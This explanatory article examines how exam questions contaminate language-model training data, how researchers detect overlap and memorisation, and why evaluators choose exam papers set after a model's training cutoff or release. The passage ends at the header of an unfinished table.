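# Exam questions in AI training data, and testing on exam papers set after the training cutoff

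## Why a published exam paper is a doubtful test of a language model

Developers and researchers often test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with exams written for people, such as bar exams, medical licensing questions, university entrance papers and olympiad problems. These exams appeal to them because most readers have some idea of what it takes to pass the bar, and because a model's result can be compared with those of thousands of human candidates. But developers take much of their training text from the internet, and many of these papers were already public when they collected it. Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers, or close copies of either in a model's training data. A contaminated model may get a question right only because the answer was in its training data, and its score then overstates how well it would do on questions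 it was not trained on.

### What an exam score is evidence of

The Multistate Bar Examination, the multiple-choice part of the exam for new lawyers in 54 US jurisdictions, has 200 questions on seven subjects, or fewer than thirty each on average, even for a subject as large as contracts. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which develops the exam, says its purpose is to assess how far an examinee can apply legal principles and legal reasoning to given facts (NCBE, 2021). Licensing boards care about the far larger number of situations that a lawyer will meet in practice, and the 200 sets of facts on the paper are a sample of those, roughly as a thousand voters in a poll are a sample of the electorate.

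*What is the right way of assessing AI?*, an essay by the assessment company No More Marking, cites the Harvard professor Daniel Koretz's principle that scores reflect "a small sample of behavior" and have value only where they support conclusions about the larger domain. The essay then considers a candidate who sees the paper the night before. Examiners disqualify that candidate whatever the mark. The mark is no longer evidence of whether the candidate is a good lawyer, because for this person the questions on the paper no longer resemble the ones the examiners left off it.

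A little arithmetic shows how much goes missing. Suppose a test-taker can answer a share *p* of questions it has never met, and simply reproduces stored answers for a share *f* of the paper. Its expected score is *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. A score of 72% then fits a true ability of 72% with no leaked questions, 60% with three-tenths of the paper leaked, or 44% with half of it leaked. One number cannot settle two unknowns. (Real recall is patchier than this, since a stored answer can be wrong or half-reproduced, but that only adds a third unknown.)

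### How exam questions get into a model

In pre-training, the first of two training stages, a language model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's announcement of the model at the centre of the dispute described below, lists the sources of that model's text as public data, such as internet data, and licensed data. It also mentions that the text includes correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Exam questions can enter the text without anyone adding them on purpose. If a revision site prints a question followed by its answer, predicting the next word on that page is practice at answering that question.

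In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. The aim is for the model to answer questions helpfully instead of just continuing text.

The training cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the pre-training text. OpenAI gave September 2021 for GPT-4, but applied that date only to the "vast majority" of the data. Post-training may also use newer material. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists post-training data as one of the ways test questions reach a model. The others are direct copies of the test files, blog posts and teaching materials that preserve a problem's structure, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a better place on a leaderboard.

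The route matters less than what arrives by it. Four cases are worth keeping apart:

- The question alone. The training text contains the wording of an item (one exam question, with its answer options if it has any) but no solution. This happens in odd places. CTAN's *2021 年普通高等学校招生全国统一考试*, a sample file in an archive of typesetting software, reproduces maths papers from the 2021 and 2023 Chinese university entrance exams, with the answer brackets blank and the header "top secret until opened" still in place. A model trained on that file gains familiarity with the wording but has no answer to reproduce.
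- The question with its answer. Here plain recall is enough to score the mark. It can also cost the mark, if the answer that circulated was wrong.
- A paraphrase or a worked solution, typically on a revision site. The wording may differ from the official paper throughout while the steps and the result carry over. As Reddy M and Karmakar point out, such copies can survive a filter that removes exact matches.
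- General study of the subject: textbooks, statutes, lecture notes, journal articles. None of it derives from the paper in question.

General study is the only one of these that an honest candidate shares with the model. Nobody calls it cheating when candidates drill past papers with answer keys and worked solutions, because those papers were set for other people. Candidates then face a new sitting, meaning one administration of the exam with its own paper, which they have not seen. But when a researcher gives a model the 2019 paper, that paper is the model's own exam. Although a web page with the 2019 answer key is legitimate practice for anyone taking the exam from 2020 onwards, its presence in the training data contaminates the model's test, as if the key had been leaked to a candidate before the exam.

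Heavy drilling makes people's exam marks harder to interpret too. No More Marking asks whether a pupil who has sat a dozen very similar past papers will really do better on an advanced maths course than one who scored lower with no preparation. That doubt is about how to interpret an otherwise valid mark, whereas a model's mark on an old paper may not be valid at all.

### How exam papers become public

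Questions from China's university entrance exam, the Gaokao, become public very quickly. The 2026 exam began on 7 June with 12.9 million people registered, according to the Education Ministry's figure in 各界导报's *2026高考作文“上新”，折射语文教育哪些新趋势* (2026). On 8 June the newspaper site 新华报业网 (2026) described the national Chinese-language papers in detail, including an essay task about how a person's understanding of a word changes and a reading passage from *Anna Karenina* in which Levin mows hay with the peasants. Question-setters at the ministry's own examination centre have also discussed the essay tasks publicly. China's state news agency, 新华社 (2021), carried their comments on 8 June 2021, the day after candidates sat the paper.

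Answers appear online soon after the questions. A revision post, 网易's *估分对答案!2026高考试题及答案网络整理!* (2026), offered the 2026 papers with answers "collected online". Its English key was reconstructed from candidates' memories. Another, 网易's *估分!2026山东高考各科试题答案下载!* (2026), did the same on the day the exam ended in Shandong province, and gave the identical string of twenty letters for the listening section. Both posts are unofficial and the key may contain mistakes, but they are good evidence of how quickly copies multiply.

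Olympiad papers are also openly available. OpenAI described the ones it gave GPT-4 as the most recent publicly available. It also gave the model the 2022 papers of the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two American school mathematics competitions. The problems were already public, but the organisers had not yet published that year's score distributions, so OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) could only extrapolate the human percentiles.

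Bar examiners also release questions, but they sell most of them. NCBE's *Study Aids* lists essay and performance questions from the last six administrations, and a booklet of 210 multiple-choice questions from earlier exams. NCBE's *Legacy Bar Exam Study Aids* lists a smaller set of free sample questions. In December 2021 NCBE began selling another 200 questions from past exams, with a key and explanations, and advertised that they did not appear in its other study aids. A question can therefore become public well after the exam in which it was used, and the publication date is what matters for contamination.

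Exam preparation companies can license the disclosed questions. Under NCBE's *2026 NextGen UBE Study Aid and Sourcebook Licensing Information* (2026), which covers the new version of the exam, a company pays at least $2,500 to start, plus royalties, and must keep the material behind a firewall and a password. The firewall and password make it harder for web crawlers to collect the questions, but a customer could still retype one on a forum, and a developer who bought a licence would have them directly.

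Medical licensing in the United States, by contrast, uses restricted-access items, which the examining body holds and does not publish openly. The USMLE, the country's three-step exam for doctors, treats its items as confidential property and forbids examinees even to reconstruct them from memory. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which co-sponsors the exam, also prohibits communicating or publishing any part of its examinations (NBME, *Support team*).

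Outside this closed pool, a good deal of material is free or for sale. The USMLE (2026) bulletin directs candidates to free practice materials on the programme's website and to self-assessments that the board sells. Doctors also revise from question banks. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 1,080 items from one of these, the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, and found through its own search that about 19% of them matched the training text. "A medical exam" in a headline about a language model can therefore mean confidential items, free samples or a commercial bank, and the risk of contamination differs a great deal between them.

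### The dispute of March 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and led with its exam results. The technical report has a table of 34 results. GPT-4 reached about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. That figure is open to dispute because the comparison may have been with people who had already failed once, as Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reports. GPT-4 also reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, the American test for admission to graduate school, and scored 92% on the theory questions for an introductory sommelier exam. Its result on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, was below the 5th percentile and is less often repeated. Fortune (2023) reported the high percentiles the same day, and Capelouto (2023) published a story about the exams, *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*,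 the day after.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a minority of the exam problems, but said it had not trained the model specifically for the exams. After its own check for text shared by the exams and the training data, it said it believed the results were representative.

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, disagreed. They replied in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* with two objections that people often treat as one.

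One reason for doubt was contamination, and Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for it came from programming, where problems are dated. The engineer Horace He had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, which is almost exactly where its training data ended. Given only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one, even though it had no internet access.

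This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised some programming problems, but it is only suggestive for the bar exam or the biology olympiad. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they could not run the same experiment on the exam questions, because they knew of no clean way to sort them by date. They relied instead on a weaker sign, sensitivity to wording. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had changed details of a business-school question in ways that would not trouble a person, and ChatGPT, then running the older GPT-3.5, got it wrong. A reader commented under the post that GPT-4 answered Mitchell's prompt correctly every time they tried it. Contamination of the exams was therefore a reasonable suspicion that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm or dismiss.

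The other objection would apply even if every question on the paper were new. An exam has construct validity when it measures the ability it claims to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor, following the linguist Emily Bender, argued that exams designed for people lack construct validity when a language model takes them. They noted that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions all day. Bar exams overweight subject knowledge, which is what a model trained on the web has most of, and underweight the practical skills that are hard to test on a standard paper.

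Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told VentureBeat that a biology test never asks whether an animal is born, lives for a while and dies, because everyone who takes the test knows this. Examiners can assume such knowledge in people, but they have no grounds to assume it in a model. Davis also found that models of the time failed very elementary maths problems written in plain language. That evidence is now dated, but the argument about what exams leave out does not depend on it.

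No More Marking argues that a score means nothing apart from the inferences it supports. It says this is an old standard that examiners already apply to people, so applying it to a machine that has passed does not change the rules after the fact. That seems right, but a human pass does not show that someone can do the job either, since NCBE itself calls the multiple-choice paper only one of several measures of competence to practise.

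The two objections overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work, so training on *any* old bar questions might inflate an estimate of how useful the model would be in a law office. On that view, memorisation is a matter of degree, and there is no objective answer to how similar a training document must be before it counts as a copy. If the aim is only to estimate how a model would do on the next sitting of the same exam, practice on other papers is fair, as it is for candidates, and only copies of the paper itself distort the estimate.

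A new exam paper does not improve construct validity. Contamination is easier to address, although Narayanan and Kapoor thought that only a fresh exam for every evaluation, or a permanently private one, could rule it out. Evaluators can search for the exam questions in the training data, if the developer gives them access, or check whether the model reproduces them. They can also use a paper from a new sitting, first made public after the training cutoff. A third option is to reword or alter published questions or write new ones.

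## Finding exam questions in training data and in a model's memory

Whether they search the training data or check what a model reproduces, evaluators have to decide how close a resemblance counts as a copy, and their results depend heavily on that decision. Researchers have reported overlap of under 1% and of over 99% for the same set of medical questions.

### How a text overlap search works

A text overlap search compares exam items with training documents and looks for shared strings of words or characters. In outline, the searcher:

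1. collects the items and decides which parts of them to look for (the question, the answer options, the answer, or all of these);
2. cleans both texts, so that differences in spacing or punctuation do not hide a match;
3. cuts each item into pieces, which may be stretches of characters or *n*-grams, meaning runs of *n* consecutive words;
4. looks the pieces up in the training documents;
5. flags an item if enough of it turns up, by a rule fixed in advance;
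6. scores the model again without the flagged items and compares the results.

Step 4 needs an index, like the one at the back of a book, because pre-training text is enormous. The open corpus described in *Dolma* (2024) has three trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Indexing is routine, but the meaning of the final percentage depends on steps 1 and 5, where developers have made very different choices.

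To check GPT-4's training data for exam questions, OpenAI removed everything except letters and digits from both the questions and the training documents. It then picked three 50-character stretches at random from each question, each about ten English words long, and flagged the question if any of the three appeared in a training document. The search covered the question and any accompanying context, but not the answer, and in some cases not the answer options either.

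Google's researchers used a much stricter definition of overlap for Med-PaLM 2, a medical model built on the company's PaLM 2. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) counted a question as overlapping only if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in a training document. They left out the answer options because websites format and order these differently, so a search that included them would miss real copies.

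Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic drug names in medical questions. Accuracy fell by 1–10%, and they named contamination of widely used pre-training data as a possible cause. They also found that 99.21% of the English test set of MedQA is in the pre-training dataset Dolma 1.6, as measured by 8-gram overlap. That test set has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

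Google found 12 of the same 1,273 questions, or 0.9%, in its own training text. The two corpora differ, and nobody outside Google can check by how much. But when Singhal and colleagues cut the required match length from 512 characters to 120 and kept the same corpus, their figure for MedQA rose to 11.15%, so the matching rule explains at least part of the gap.

The "whole question" clause also makes short questions more likely to count as overlapping. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, report an average length of 167 tokens for MedQA questions and 19 for those in MedMCQA, a set taken from Indian medical entrance exams. Many MedQA questions therefore counted only if they shared 512 characters with a training document, while a typical MedMCQA question counted if its one short sentence appeared in one. Google's overlap figures were 0.9% for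 MedQA and 21.4% for MedMCQA. Some of that difference may reflect the length of the questions more than the model's exposure to them.

### One invented item under the three rules

Suppose an exam contains this question:

> A 58-year-old beekeeper comes to the physician because of a 3-week history of burning pain in both feet. He drinks a bottle of wine every day. Physical examination shows no other abnormalities. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?

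It has 41 words, or 199 letters and digits. Four imaginary web pages show what the training data might contain. The first, on a revision site, copies the question but replaces "burning" with "severe". The second makes the same change, also replaces "wine" with "beer", and drops the word "other". The third asks what is wrong with a man who keeps bees, has had sore feet for three weeks and drinks a bottle of wine a day. The fourth is unrelated to the exam, but has a question about a child with a cough that ends with the same two stock sentences as the exam question.

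| Training page | Three random 50-character samples | Whole question or 512 characters | One shared run of eight words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with one word changed | Found about 95% of the time | Missed | Found |
| Copy with three small changes | Found about 35% of the time | Missed | Found |
| Full paraphrase | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unrelated question, same stock ending | Wrongly flagged about 58% of the time | Not flagged | Wrongly flagged |

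The percentages come from counting the 150 places where a 50-character sample can start in this item. Changing "burning" alters 56 of the 150 possible samples, and the search misses the copy only if all three samples it uses are among those 56, which happens about 5% of the time. After three small changes, 130 of the 150 are altered and the search misses the copy about two times in three. The stock ending is 87 characters long, so 38 of the 150 possible samples lie wholly inside it and would match the question about the child.

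Searching for short shared strings finds edited copies, but it also flags boilerplate, which is common in medical questions. The 99.21% figure should therefore be read with caution. If one shared run of eight words is enough to count as a match, a corpus with many *other* licensing questions could produce a figure nearly that high. Long strings rarely match by accident, but a single edit is enough to make the search miss a short item. Very short items can also still match by accident. For example, "Which vitamin deficiency causes beriberi?" might appear word for word on a health website whose author never saw the exam.

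None of these rules can find the paraphrase or show whether the answer was on the page. They count an exam paper with blank answer brackets as a match, just as they would a worked solution.

### What OpenAI and Google found

The share of each exam that OpenAI's search flagged ranged from none to all. The table lists the multiple-choice sections with the most overlap and gives GPT-4's scores as rounded percentages. The AP exams are college-level tests for American school pupils, the LSAT is the law school admission test, and the MKSAP is the previously mentioned question bank for doctors.

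| Section | Questions | Flagged | Score on all | Score on unflagged | Score on flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 55 | 82% | 73 | 60 | 76 |
| AP US History | 55 | 64% | 96 | 100 | 94 |
| AP English Language | 45 | 53% | 53 | 48 | 58 |
| LSAT | 100 | 39% | 76 | 84 | 64 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 35% | 83 | 88 | 71 |
| AP World History | 55 | 27% | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| GRE Verbal | 40 | 25% | 98 | 97 | 100 |
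| AP US Government | 55 | 24% | 89 | 88 | 92 |
| SAT Reading | 52 | 23% | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| MKSAP | 1,080 | 19% | 75 | 75 | 73 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 18% | 72 | 71 | 73 |
| AP Psychology | 100 | 16% | 95 | 95 | 94 |

In the remaining multiple-choice sections, OpenAI flagged less than 14% of the questions. Dropping them changed the score by less than two points in every section except AP Macroeconomics, where it fell from 77% to 73%. The search flagged one of the 25 problems on each AMC paper, and GPT-4 got both wrong. It flagged 3% of the biology olympiad semifinal and none of the bar exam. Both GRE writing prompts and all the essay questions in the two AP English exams were in the training data, so OpenAI had no unflagged questions left to score in those sections.

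OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect, because removing the flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them. On the LSAT, for example, GPT-4's scaled score rose from 163 to 169, or from about the 88th percentile to the 97th.

Having seen a question is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the lower score on flagged questions in the LSAT row probably has another cause. The flagged questions may have been harder, and chance could account for some of the gap between 25 right out of 39 flagged questions and 51 out of 61 others. The search may also have matched a reading passage and not the question about it. That seems likely for AP English Literature, because examiners ask about published poems and prose and OpenAI's search included the accompanying context. Much of the 82% flagged in that exam may be literature that was on the web for reasons unrelated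 to the exam.

In OpenAI's detailed table of these results, the caption misdescribes the "degradation" column. It defines degradation as the uncontaminated score minus the contaminated one, but the numbers are the relative change from the overall score to the unflagged score. For the LSAT, the column gives 10%, while the gap between unflagged and flagged questions is nearly 20 points.

The MKSAP row is the most informative because it is the only one with many questions in both the flagged and unflagged groups. GPT-4 scored 73.0% on the 200 or so flagged questions and 75.1% on the 880 unflagged ones. A rough 95% interval for the effect of being flagged runs from nine points worse to five points better. Even a five-point benefit would have raised the total score by less than one point, assuming the flagged questions were otherwise as difficult as the rest. This is decent evidence that the copies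 this search could find did not inflate GPT-4's result on this test. By contrast, AP English Literature has only ten unflagged questions, of which GPT-4 got six right.

OpenAI acknowledged that its method could produce false matches and miss real ones. It also said that it had not explicitly checked the post-training data, which it thought too small to contain many of the exam questions. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of smaller models on bar questions, notes that outsiders cannot verify the claim that GPT-4's bar result was free of contamination.

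Google's results were similar on the whole. Med-PaLM 2 did slightly better on overlapping questions in six of nine test sets, but only MedMCQA had enough flagged items (893) for a statistically significant difference, with 75.0% correct on those items and 70.5% on the rest. That difference would add about one percentage point to the score on the whole set. On MedQA the model got 11 of the 12 overlapping questions right, but with so few questions, overlap could have helped a lot, hurt a lot or made no difference. The closest to an exception was the college medicine part of MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Med-PaLM 2 scored 91.5% on the 47 overlapping questions there and 78.6% on the rest, a difference just short of significance.

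Singhal and colleagues noted that they could not identify the questions whose answers were also in the training text, and that the difference might be larger for those questions. This is the most serious weakness of both analyses, because questions copied without answers dilute any effect of those copied with answers.

### Overlap in post-training data

Google's search covered only the text used to train the base model. In post-training, Google trained Med-PaLM 2 on 10,178 MedQA questions and 182,822 MedMCQA questions, all from the portions of those sets reserved for training. These portions are meant to be separate from the test questions, but a developer that trains only on them can still contaminate a test, because exam question sets reuse questions from one another. *MedPsy* (2026), which presents two small medical models, describes an audit that found MedQA training items in the test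 portion of another set, MedXpertQA, and MedMCQA training items that overlapped with the test portion of AfriMedQA.

The clearest count comes from *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* (Agha and Anwar, 2026). Agha and Anwar had 30,058 candidate examples for further training an open model in medicine. They indexed 16,303 questions from ten public medical evaluation sets, then discarded every example whose question matched one of these exactly or shared any run of 13 words with one. This removed 4,015 examples, or 13.4%. All but four came from two sources, a collection of worked reasoning on USMLE questions and a dataset called MedReason.

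Only 188 of the 4,015 were exact matches. The other 3,827 shared at least 13 words with an evaluation question, but some of them probably shared only stock wording, since the stock ending of the beekeeper item is itself 15 words long. Removing them all suited Agha and Anwar's purpose, because losing a few good training examples does little harm, while leaving in a leaked question could spoil the test. As an estimate of how much of the data consisted of near-verbatim copies, though, 13.4% is the upper figure and 0.6% the lower. They also pointed out that they could clean only their own examples. The model they started from, Qwen3.6-27B, came out after the evaluation sets did and may already have been trained on the questions.

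Paraphrased questions require a different check, such as the one described in *Med42* (2024). It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developers compared each test question with their post-training examples and flagged it if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction, exceeded 0.8. They flagged 73 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, and excluding these lowered their two models' scores by 0.6 and 0.5 points.

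A check like this might well find the reworded beekeeper question. But many of the flagged pairs were different questions about similar diseases, and practising on those is closer to ordinary study than to seeing the exam paper in advance. Someone has to read the pairs to tell reworded questions from different ones.

### What an outsider can do

An evaluator who lacks the training data can use a completion probe, which gives the model the first part of an item and measures how closely it reproduces the rest. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, devised one called MELD, short for "memorization effects Levenshtein detector". They cut each item in half, gave GPT-4 the first half, had it generate text as long as the second half, and compared its output with the original. They set the temperature to zero so that the model chose the most likely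 token at each step instead of a random one.

The comparison uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The similarity is

1 − (distance ÷ largest possible distance),

where the largest possible distance is the length of the longer text. Nori and colleagues called a result of 0.95 or more a near-exact match.

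The beekeeper item has 246 characters with spaces and punctuation, so the model sees the first 123, which end at "He drinks a bottle". Suppose it then writes the rest of the question correctly but leaves out "other". Restoring that word and its space takes six insertions, and the similarity is 1 − 6/123, or 0.951, which just passes. If the model also writes "every evening" for "every day", the distance is 13 and the similarity 0.894, which does not. (The algorithm printed in the paper uses a slightly different formula, twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length, and would give the first attempt 0.975.)

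This item is a poor test of memorization. Most of its second half is stock phrasing, which a model could produce after reading other medical questions, without having seen this one. A question about a patient with a sodium of 131, a recent trip to Lisbon and a brother with gout would be a much better test, because a model is unlikely to guess those details.

Nori and colleagues ran MELD on two sets of official USMLE practice questions, one bought from the NBME and one free on the programme's website. GPT-4 never reached 50% overlap on either set. On SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading comprehension questions, it reproduced 17% of the questions with 99% overlap, which shows that the probe can detect memorised text in GPT-4.

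### What a match proves

Nori and colleagues described MELD as having high precision but unknown recall. This means the model has very probably memorised any item MELD flags, but nobody knows what share of memorised items MELD catches.

The precision is high because a model is unlikely to reproduce an item by luck. Even if a model that had never seen an item could guess each hidden word correctly half the time, which is generous, it would get thirty in a row right only about once in a billion attempts. The obvious explanation for close copying of distinctive text is therefore that the model was trained on it. A match doesn't show whether the model also learned the answer.

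A model that fails to reproduce a question's text may still have encountered the question in training. It may have trained on a paraphrase, or seen the original once and kept the answer without the wording. MELD cannot detect a remembered answer because it does not involve prompting the model for one. After post-training, a model may also comment on half a question instead of continuing it, or its developer may have trained it not to recite. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, says that such probes cannot guarantee that a model has not seen the data. Singhal and colleagues recommended searching the training text instead wherever possible.

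These limits matter for recent comparisons between developers. Shao and colleagues ran MELD on questions from eight medical datasets. OpenAI's models had a median similarity of 20–25%, which is probably close to the score for two unrelated passages of English. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights anyone can download, scored substantially higher. Some reproduced questions from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with over 95% of the characters correct.

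The high scores are good evidence that those models had memorised some MMLU questions. But when the researchers read the high-scoring cases from MedMCQA and another set, MedExQA, they attributed some of them to standard medical terminology rather than memorisation.

The low scores for OpenAI's models are less informative. Shao and colleagues based their main comparisons on these models because they seemed to have the lowest contamination risk, but a model that has seen the questions and does not recite them would also score low on MELD.

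*MedFact* (2025) reports a similar probe on Chinese medical texts from a non-public source, which the models had almost certainly not seen. Nine models were given the first half of each text and had to continue it. Their overlap with the real second half stayed below 0.155 on ROUGE-1, a word-based measure that runs from 0 to 1. MELD uses a different scale, so the numbers are not comparable, but an evaluator could use private texts in the same way to find the overlap score to expect without memorisation for a given model and type of exam. Other researchers have applied completion tests to competition mathematics.

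### Whether contamination raises the score

A model can train on a question without getting better at answering it. The analyses by OpenAI and Google compare flagged questions with different questions, which may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the training data. To measure the effect of training on test questions, researchers have to train models with and without the same questions and compare them.

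In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions into the training text of small models with up to 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They varied how often each question appeared and how much other text the models were trained on. When a model was trained on about as much text as a standard rule of thumb recommends for its size, even minor contamination raised its scores. With more than five times that amount, models could forget questions that had appeared as many as 144 times. Many developers now train on that much text or more.

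This fits a result from DataComp-LM (2024), which compares ways of filtering web text for pre-training. DataComp-LM removed overlapping test items from the training data, and the resulting model's scores did not fall.

These experiments make it plausible that a past paper seen only once, early in a large model's pre-training, adds little or nothing to the model's mark. They are weaker evidence about a paper copied by dozens of revision sites, since it would keep appearing throughout training. Post-training examples are a greater worry because they come last, with little further text to make the model forget them. Further post-training may not remove test questions the model has already memorised. Agha and Anwar cite evidence that memorised medical questions survive it. A 1% overlap in post-training data could therefore raise an exam score more than a 20% overlap in the pre-training web text.

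## Choosing an exam sitting the model cannot have seen

An evaluator who cannot search the training data can use an exam paper that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Confirming this requires only a few dates, most of them public. But evaluators often record only one date for the exam and one for the model, so their conclusion depends on which dates they chose.

### The dates to record

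For each exam paper and each model, the evaluator writes down:

1. the day candidates sat the paper;
2. the day the questions first circulated in any form, including press reports, candidates' recollections and commentaries by preparation schools;
3. the day the official answer key appeared, and the day any unofficial key did;
4. the model's stated training cutoff (developers often give only a month, so the safe reading is its last day);
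5. the day the developer released the exact version under test;
6. the day or days of the test run.

The evaluator then switches off web search and keeps a record of the exact model version.

An exam's questions and answers can become public at very different times. Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, used the theory papers of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In February 2026, seven months after the contest, the official website had the problems but not the official solutions. Those were on an unofficial site, where two earlier groups of researchers had found them. Anyone who checked only the official site would have wrongly concluded that the answers were not public.

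The date of the test run matters because a model with web search can look up an exam paper even if it was published after the model's training cutoff. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, tested four chatbots on Japan's national medical examination in August 2025, more than three months after the health ministry had published the latest exam paper and its answers. They turned search off in three of the chatbots. Grok-4 had no setting for this, so they told it in the prompt not to search, which is weaker protection because a model can fail to follow an instruction. Huang could not run his own test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think because it was available only in the Gemini app, which, as far as he knew, does not let users disable search.

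Developers also sell different models under one name. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024 on mock exams for financial analysts. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested the version dated 20 November 2024 on questions about hearing disorders. An exam sat in October 2024 is newer than the first version but older than the second.

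Some model names include no date. Li and colleagues list eleven model identifiers, and two of them, including "gemini-2.5-pro", are aliases, so the company can change the model behind the name without telling anyone. Release dates also need checking. Liu and colleagues say that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025, while Patel and colleagues list a version dated 17 June. The difference doesn't matter for an exam held in February, but it could decide whether the paper for the physics olympiad, held on 21 July, counts as new.

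### Why a stated cutoff is not enough

Huang built an agent around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agent, a program that calls the model several times and combines its attempts, scored full marks on the olympiad's three theory problems in each of five runs. Google gives January 2025 as the model's cutoff, and contestants sat the theory paper almost six months later, on 21 July 2025. Going by these dates, the paper was new to the model.

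Huang thinks this is too optimistic. Google released the model on 19 February 2026, seven months after the contest. He argues that pre-training is very expensive, so developers commonly build several successive models by post-training the same pre-trained one. The term "knowledge cutoff" has no public definition, he says, but most people take it to mean the last day of data collection for pre-training. A developer can therefore add newer material in post-training without making the stated cutoff false, and Huang sees nothing unethical in that. He concludes that a model may have trained on any paper that was public before its release.

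The dates of Google's own models fit this account. Liu and colleagues give January 2025 as the cutoff of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although Google released the second about eight months after the first and so had more time to collect post-training data for it. The physics olympiad took place between the two releases. Its exam paper could not have been in the training data of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it may have been in that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, even though the two models have the same stated cutoff.

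Huang's argument shows that Google could have trained on the olympiad problems, but he has no evidence that it did, and some of his results are evidence against simple recall. The official solution to one part of problem 3 contains an algebra error, yet the agent gave the correct formula every time. In one part of problem 2, five of the model's twenty initial attempts gave a force the wrong sign, and the agent corrected them only when it combined attempts. A model that had memorized the official answer would be unlikely to get the sign wrong that often.

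These signs are weaker than they look, though. Reinforcement learning can train a model on a problem and its final answer alone, which may make the model better at the problem without giving it a solution to recite. Developers also want hard problems with checked answers for post-training.

### What each standard costs

An evaluator might require only that the exam paper became public after the model's stated training cutoff. This protects against pre-training on the paper if the developer stated the cutoff accurately. A stricter standard is that the paper became public after the developer released the exact version under test. This also protects against post-training on the paper, because that version's training ended before the questions were available. GAOKAO-Eval, which tests models on China's university entrance exam, follows the stricter standard by using only models released before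 the exam.

How much a stricter rule limits the choice of papers depends on how long after its cutoff a model is released. Counting from the end of the cutoff month, the gap was a little over four months for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about seven for Grok-4, ten for GPT-5 and nearly thirteen for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An exam held once a year has roughly a *g*-in-12 chance of falling inside a gap of *g* months. If an evaluator accepts any paper newer than the cutoff, the chance that a given annual exam has a suitable sitting on the day of release is about one in three for Claude Opus 4.1 and five in six for GPT-5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a suitable sitting is practically certain.

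An evaluator who accepts only exam papers newer than the model's release will have none to use on release day. The wait for an annual exam averages six months and can last a year. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the first physics olympiad that qualifies is in the summer of 2026.

Huang considers such waiting impractical because developers release new versions every few months. He points out that the benchmark results published with a new model usually come from problems that were already public, so they carry the same risk as his own results. He advises running the tests anyway and interpreting them with caution.

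Testing on a paper set after the training cutoff but before the model's release is reasonable for an early look at a new model. However, evaluators can say that the model *could not* have seen a paper only if the paper is newer than the release. Developers could remove much of this difficulty by publishing the date of the newest material in their post-training data. A sitting after that date would be as good as one after the release, and would often be available months earlier.

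The stricter standard still has a gap, because examiners sometimes reuse material. A new olympiad paper can contain a problem that appeared elsewhere years before.

### Japan's medical examination, dated in full

Liu and colleagues chose their papers with dates in mind. The examination has 400 questions a year, some with images such as X-rays. They used the 2019 paper, which all four models could have met in training, and the 2025 paper, which they believed none had. They dropped seven of the 2019 questions, four because they were invalid and three because the images were not public. Each question went into a fresh chat with the model's memory function off, except for linked questions, which shared a chat. Adding up the study's counts for questions with and without images gives these results:

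| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Correct on 2019 paper (of 393) | Correct on 2025 paper (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
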